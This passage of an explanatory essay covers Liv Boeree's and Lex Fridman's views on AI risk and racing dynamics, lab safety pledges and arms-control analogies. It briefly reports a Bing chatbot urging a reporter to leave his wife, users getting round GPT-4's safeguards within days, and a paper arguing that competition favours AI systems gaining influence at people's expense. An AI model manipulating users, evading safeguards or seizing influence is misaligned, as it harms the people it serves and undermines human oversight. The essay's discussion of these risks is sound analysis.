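### Whether AI would keep people alive

In his last argument, Fridman said he was "pretty sure" that AI in general would preserve people, because they are capable of beauty and kindness. He joked that it might keep them in a zoo, where a PhD student would prod them with a stick.

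Boeree had her own version of this hope. She said a truly wise and superintelligent machine should be able to create abundance, so it would have no need to kill anyone. The universe is huge, so the machine could leave people a little pocket of it, and it should not have to worry that they would build a rival.

An AI would indeed lose little by leaving people alone. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so even an AI collecting the Sun's energy could spare the planet its share. A paperclip maximiser would still take that light because it places no value on people, while an AI that cared about them slightly might leave it. Abundance therefore helps only if the machine has some concern for people, and beauty and kindness are reasons to save them only if it values those qualities. Boeree's hope depends on the wisdom that she had just said nobody can guarantee. Fridman's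 zoo might also count as an existential catastrophe if people could never leave.

### Time, hope and better rules

The two agreed on much of what to do. Fridman hoped AI would develop slowly enough for people to debate and modify each version as it became more intelligent. Boeree welcomed anything that slowed things down and said that "everyone needs to chill out". Fridman also wanted to redesign the game from within, for example by being kind online and inviting others to try it. Boeree thought people had to try, and that they should also start better companies and put pressure on whoever controls the rules.

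Both also valued hope as a reason to keep working. Boeree has faith that something out there wants humanity to win, but said people would have to find the solutions themselves. She called helpful beliefs that may be false "useful fictions". Fridman had seen the power of such beliefs in Ukraine, where almost every soldier he asked put the chance of victory at 100%. Such confidence can keep someone going, but it is a poor basis for deciding how long to test an AI system, which requires an honest estimate of the danger.

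### Fridman's later view of the risk

Fridman told Pichai in 2025 that his p(doom), the probability that AGI and then superintelligence will destroy human civilisation, was about 10%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates of 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, around 20% from Elon Musk and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton calls all such numbers wild guesses. Fridman's figure is consistent with what he told Boeree, since it makes doom unlikely, but it is high enough to justify a great deal of caution.

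Fridman also told Pichai on his podcast that people should compare this risk with the probability of doom without AI, because AI might save civilisation from other threats. If those threats carried an 18% chance of doom over a century, and AI removed them but carried a 10% risk of its own, building it would be safer than never building it. But this argument, like Boeree's that humanity may need AGI to coordinate it, supports building AI eventually more than it supports hurrying.

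Pichai thought the underlying risk was "actually pretty high" but was optimistic because people would unite against it as it grew. Fridman agreed that people come together when a threat becomes concrete. Boeree's stadium example shows that people can all see a problem and still fail to fix it. If rival developers feared disaster enough, though, none of them would still have an incentive to rush. Pichai's hope depends on developers recognising the danger in time and agreeing about it.

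Fridman still tends to ask who will win. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*, his interview with the AI researchers Nathan Lambert and Sebastian Raschka, opens with the competition between China and the United States. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, from July 2025, he asked Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about the company's chances of winning. Hassabis answered that this was the wrong way to look at it, and that those leading the field had a responsibility to bring the technology safely into the world. Fridman agreed, and suggested that rival labs work together on science or even a video game to keep their leaders on good terms.

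Fridman told Hassabis that states would eventually use AGI for conflict. But he was hopeful because he thought chatbots brought the whole of humanity into the discussion, and that the more people took part, the more they would guide the technology. Chatbots let people see for themselves what AI can do, but that will guide its development only if people vote, spend or campaign based on what they have learned.

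## Boeree's later work on the AI race

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked Boeree what the reverse of Moloch would be, and she introduced a character she had already thought of, called Win-Win. She described Moloch as red and black and fixated on winning, a god of lose-lose who poses as a god of win-lose. Win-Win is purple and turquoise, wise but mischievous, and also fond of games. It keeps zero-sum contests small enough to control their side effects and otherwise prefers cooperation. When they discussed Win-Win as an antidote to Moloch, she admitted, "I don't know how it's gonna do that."

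Boeree proposed a rough order in which people first decide which values keep a society happy, healthy and safe, then build institutions around those values, and only then choose their technology. She thought Silicon Valley was doing this backwards. She also told young listeners to look for win-win situations, but warned that clever people can talk themselves into seeing one where none exists. That warning applies to an AI company that believes its own success is good for everyone.

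Boeree named her podcast, Win-Win, after the character. Its first episode, in 2023, was a conversation with Daniel Schmachtenberger, who had given her the phrase "generator function". According to the podcast's chapter list, they reached the AI race after 58 minutes and spent a little over four minutes on cooperation on AI. Another chapter covers how AI speeds up existing problems. Boeree made her own version of that argument on Hear This Idea. If AI makes marketing more effective, an alcohol company will sell more alcohol and a meth dealer will sell more meth. AI can therefore do harm even when it does exactly what its user wants.

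### The TED talk

Boeree offered a more practical answer in her October 2023 TED talk, *The Dark Side of Competition in AI*. She began with competition that works, such as car makers trying to outdo each other on safety, then gave examples of competition going wrong, such as beauty filters, clickbait, plastic pollution and deforestation. She did not think capitalism alone was to blame.

She argued that AI companies competing for computing power, funding and talented staff are in the same position. Investors add to the pressure because they want returns sooner than a public-spirited mission is likely to provide.

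Boeree compared AGI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions and said it deserved reverence rather than a corporate fight for users. Her example of the wrong attitude was a remark about Google by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella: "I want people to know we made them dance." Nadella said this in February 2023, as Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. About a week later, the chatbot urged a *New York Times* reporter to leave his wife.

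On Ground Truths, Boeree told Eric Topol that the remark reminded her of herself as a young poker player. Wanting to crush an opponent is useful in poker, where everyone has chosen to play and the losses fall mostly on the players, but nobody outside the AI companies has agreed to take part in the AI race.

In the talk, Boeree said that countries had escaped such traps before, by saving the ozone layer and cutting nuclear arsenals, and that smart regulation might help with AI. But she thought the AI companies had the most influence. She said their leaders should admit the risks, accept less success for their own company when the common good requires it, and start a race to the top, in which developers gain by being safer than their rivals. They could compete, for example, to have the strictest security criteria or do the most alignment research.

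She credited OpenAI with promising a fifth of its computing power to alignment and Anthropic with its Responsible Scaling Policy, but noted that these were mostly words so far. She ended by telling the audience to change the game instead of hating the players. This is good advice, though her own plan relied on the players to change the game.

### What restraint costs a willing leader

Boeree asked for feedback when she posted the talk on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. A commenter who works on AI alignment and game theory praised almost all of it but doubted the part about leaders, because a chief executive who refused to play Moloch's game might lose their job. The commenter guessed that what matters most is how free leaders are to hold back and what they would lose by doing so, perhaps along with how willing they are.

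The objection can even give a careful leader a reason to keep racing. Suppose a six-month pause would lower the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point, but there is an 80% chance that the board would replace the leader with someone who cancels it. On average, the pause would then lower the risk by only 0.2 points. If the leader could instead stay and make smaller improvements that lower it by 0.5 points, the pause would be the better choice only if the chance of dismissal were below 50%. But a leader who merely wants to keep the job can make the same calculation, and outsiders cannot easily check the 80% estimate.

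These pressures showed in an odd way at OpenAI a month after the talk, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and almost the entire staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. He was back within five days. Boeree told Topol she had heard that the dispute was about Altman misleading the board rather than about safety, but said she was speculating. Whatever the reason, the board had the formal power to remove him but could not make the decision last. A leader who wants to slow down needs the support of employees and investors as well as directors.

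Boeree herself later described the pressure from employees. In The Last Invention's *The Scouts* (2025), she said some people she knows at the labs are embarrassed by products that misbehave and would like more time to test them. But labs that delay may lose engineers who want to work on the newest and best models.

### What happened to the two pledges

OpenAI made its promise in July 2023, in an announcement called *Introducing Superalignment*. It said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to aligning superintelligent AI. That amount would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI acquired more computing power. If a company doubles its computing power every year, 20% of what it had at the start is 10% of the total after one year and just over 1% after four.

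Even so, the team apparently did not get it. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team and spread its work among other groups. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". That month *Fortune*, citing people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down requests for chips. OpenAI did not give competition as the reason. Leike's complaint fits Boeree's account of commercial pressure, but a company with no rivals might also prefer to use its chips for products.

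Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, set conditions instead of a budget. It defined AI Safety Levels that required stricter protections for more dangerous models. Anthropic would pause training if its models became more capable than its protections could handle, and would wait until the protections caught up. A revision in October 2024 added that Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

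Anthropic did carry out part of the policy. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third safety level, with tighter security and filters to block help with weapons, because the company could not rule out that the model needed these protections. They required money and effort but did not require the company to stop.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Version 3 of the policy separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from stronger measures that it thinks the whole industry should take. It also introduced regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. Anthropic explained that the science of measuring dangerous capabilities had proved less clear-cut than it hoped and that governments had been slow to act. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections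 would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

This strongly supports the commenter's point about cost, although no board had to fire anyone. Anthropic's leaders were willing to make the promise, but withdrew it themselves when keeping it looked too expensive. Their argument may be correct, because a pause by one company achieves little if the others use the time to overtake it. But any company in a race can make that argument, and it assumes that the world is safer with that company near the front. Boeree's warning about convincing yourself that something is win-win applies here, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's leaders were wrong.

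### Whether safety can win customers

The race to the top had some early success. In December 2023 OpenAI published a framework similar to Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But companies can also copy each other's exceptions. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, much as Anthropic had six months earlier.

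Boeree's example of car makers helps explain the difficulty. Someone who buys a safer car is less likely to die in it, and crash tests let buyers compare cars. Someone who buys access to a safer AI model benefits if it makes fewer mistakes or leaks less data. But if it also lowers the risk of a global catastrophe, nearly all of that benefit goes to other people, so the customer has little reason to pay for it. Competition for customers will therefore tend to improve everyday reliability much more than protection against the disasters that worry Boeree most. Somebody else has to reward that protection, such as a government that buys only from companies that meet a standard.

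Regulation can do this more directly. On Hear This Idea, Boeree called it the best mechanism so far for limiting the harm that companies do to others, and cited rules for casinos and polluters. Her host added that the law should make clear who is liable when an AI model causes harm. A rule that binds every competitor answers the EA Forum objection well, because a careful leader no longer loses ground by obeying it. In the two-lab game, if the labs do not care about disaster at all, a penalty of more than 19 for rushing would make caution the better choice whatever the rival did. But the penalty must apply to both labs, which is difficult when they are in different countries.

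### If alignment were easy

How much restraint is worthwhile depends on how hard the technical problem is. Boeree would welcome more competition if alignment were easy, but she told Topol that AI must also not fall easily into the wrong hands. If either condition fails, she said, going faster makes things worse because we are heading in the wrong direction.

Her second condition matters because an AI that perfectly obeys its owner could still help a terrorist build a pathogen. Solving alignment in this narrow sense would therefore not be enough for her to welcome a race. She saw no clear way to prevent such misuse, because she feared both government control over what people may read and a world in which anyone can get instructions for making a pathogen.

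She cited GPT-4 as evidence that the problem is not easy. OpenAI had tested it for six months, she said, yet users found ways around its safeguards within days. This shows that developers could not predict everything their model would do. It is weaker evidence for slowing down, since the flaws that testing had missed were found only after the public had access. More time helps if developers use it to learn something, for instance by releasing a model to a small group first.

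She hoped the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who expect people to stay in control, would be proved right. But she thought the burden of proof lay with AI's builders, because billions of people who never agreed to the gamble would share the losses. That is a fair standard for a risk of extinction, but the airtight proof she asked for may be impossible for any complex system. A regulator would have to choose an acceptable level of risk, and her argument does not include one.

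### Treaties and the problem of cheating

Boeree's hope that rivals can agree rests on a few precedents. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. The world's nuclear arsenal has fallen from more than 60,000 warheads to around 12,000, and she adds that Argentina chose not to build nuclear weapons. Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 to keep the continent for peaceful science.

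In each case restraint required fairly little sacrifice, or the agreement reduced the sacrifice. Industry developed substitutes for the ozone-destroying gases, and the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Antarctica offered little immediate profit. The United States and the Soviet Union could scrap thousands of warheads and still have enough to deter an attack. A country that gives up superintelligence has no obvious substitute for it, and may fear that the first country to build it would gain permanent control.

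The nuclear case is still the most useful one, because the two sides were bitter rivals. In 1987, two years before the Berlin Wall fell, they signed a treaty eliminating a class of missiles and allowed inspectors into each other's bases. In The Last Invention, Boeree credited checks like these and a gradual exchange of cuts. Small steps help because a side that keeps its word risks little if the other cheats. If two countries renewed a pause in AI development every month, after inspections, each would risk falling roughly a month behind instead of several years.

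Inspections would have to be very good, though. Suppose a country gains *G* if it cheats undetected and loses *L* if inspectors catch it. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection is above *G*/(*G* + *L*), which is 50% if the gain equals the loss and 90% if the gain is nine times as large. A hidden project to build superintelligence could shift the balance of power far more than one hidden warhead among thousands. It helps inspectors that training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. But as algorithms improve, the same result needs fewer chips, so any limit would have to tighten over time.

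### Her guests and her own position

Several of Boeree's guests have called for much firmer restraint than a race to the top. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and appeared on episode 17 of her podcast, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a paper she recommends, that competition between companies and between armies will favour AI systems that gain influence at people's expense, even if nobody wants that outcome. Episode 42, about not building superintelligence at all, featured Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who has proposed legal limits on the computing power AI systems may use, and Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bourgon has since discussed an agreement between the United States and China, with chip tracking and inspections, in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous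 AI?* (2026).

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the guest on the Win-Win Podcast episode *Daniel Kokotajlo*, which has almost twenty minutes on AI policy. He and his co-authors have since written "AI 2040", a plan for delaying superintelligence. According to Lawfare, its central idea is that the United States and China should be very open with each other about AI research so that they don't race.

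Openness on its own could backfire. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing rivals' capabilities makes teams less careful, but those teams choose their safety levels once and cannot respond to each other. If each country could also see how careful the other was, and slow down only as long as the other did, openness would make an agreement possible. The plan therefore needs to reveal what each country is doing about safety as well as how advanced its models are.

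Boeree has moved some way toward her guests' views. In The Last Invention in November 2025, she asked governments to exhaust diplomacy before trying anything else. She said that under current conditions the race between the United States and China was a contest to see who could go off a cliff fastest, and that hostile talk about China was making it worse. She had put most of the responsibility on company leaders two years earlier, but now she asked for some sympathy for them because they were caught in the trap too. She still thought those with the most power should face the most pressure.

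Her goal has changed less than her emphasis. In 2022 she already welcomed anything that slowed AI down, and she cited treaties in the TED talk. She still wants the benefits of advanced AI and thinks people need greater intelligence to solve problems such as climate change. If a race were unavoidable, she would prefer that the United States win it, because she values personal freedom. She doubted that anyone could win safely as things stood, so for her this is a last resort. Preferences like this keep a race going, because people in China can reason the same way about their own country.

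The philosopher William MacAskill, interviewed on the same programme, argued that never building superintelligence would be very bad and that delaying it for decades would result in many deaths. Boeree did not make that argument there, but she did not endorse a permanent ban. She called herself a "wisdom accelerator", meaning that she wants institutions and values to develop faster so that they can guide the technology. She had described the same order of work to Fridman three years earlier. She also discussed new institutions in the Future of Life Institute's *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* (2023).

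She hopes that education can help by teaching people to see Moloch, rather than each other, as the enemy. Understanding the trap does not by itself free people from it, and influencers who hated their own filters still used them. But it can make restraint easier if engineers stay at a company that slows down, or if voters reward a government that signs a treaty. It could also change the minds of developers who race because they think the danger is small. Those effects might take many years, and Boeree's own order of work, with values first and technology last, requires delaying the technology.
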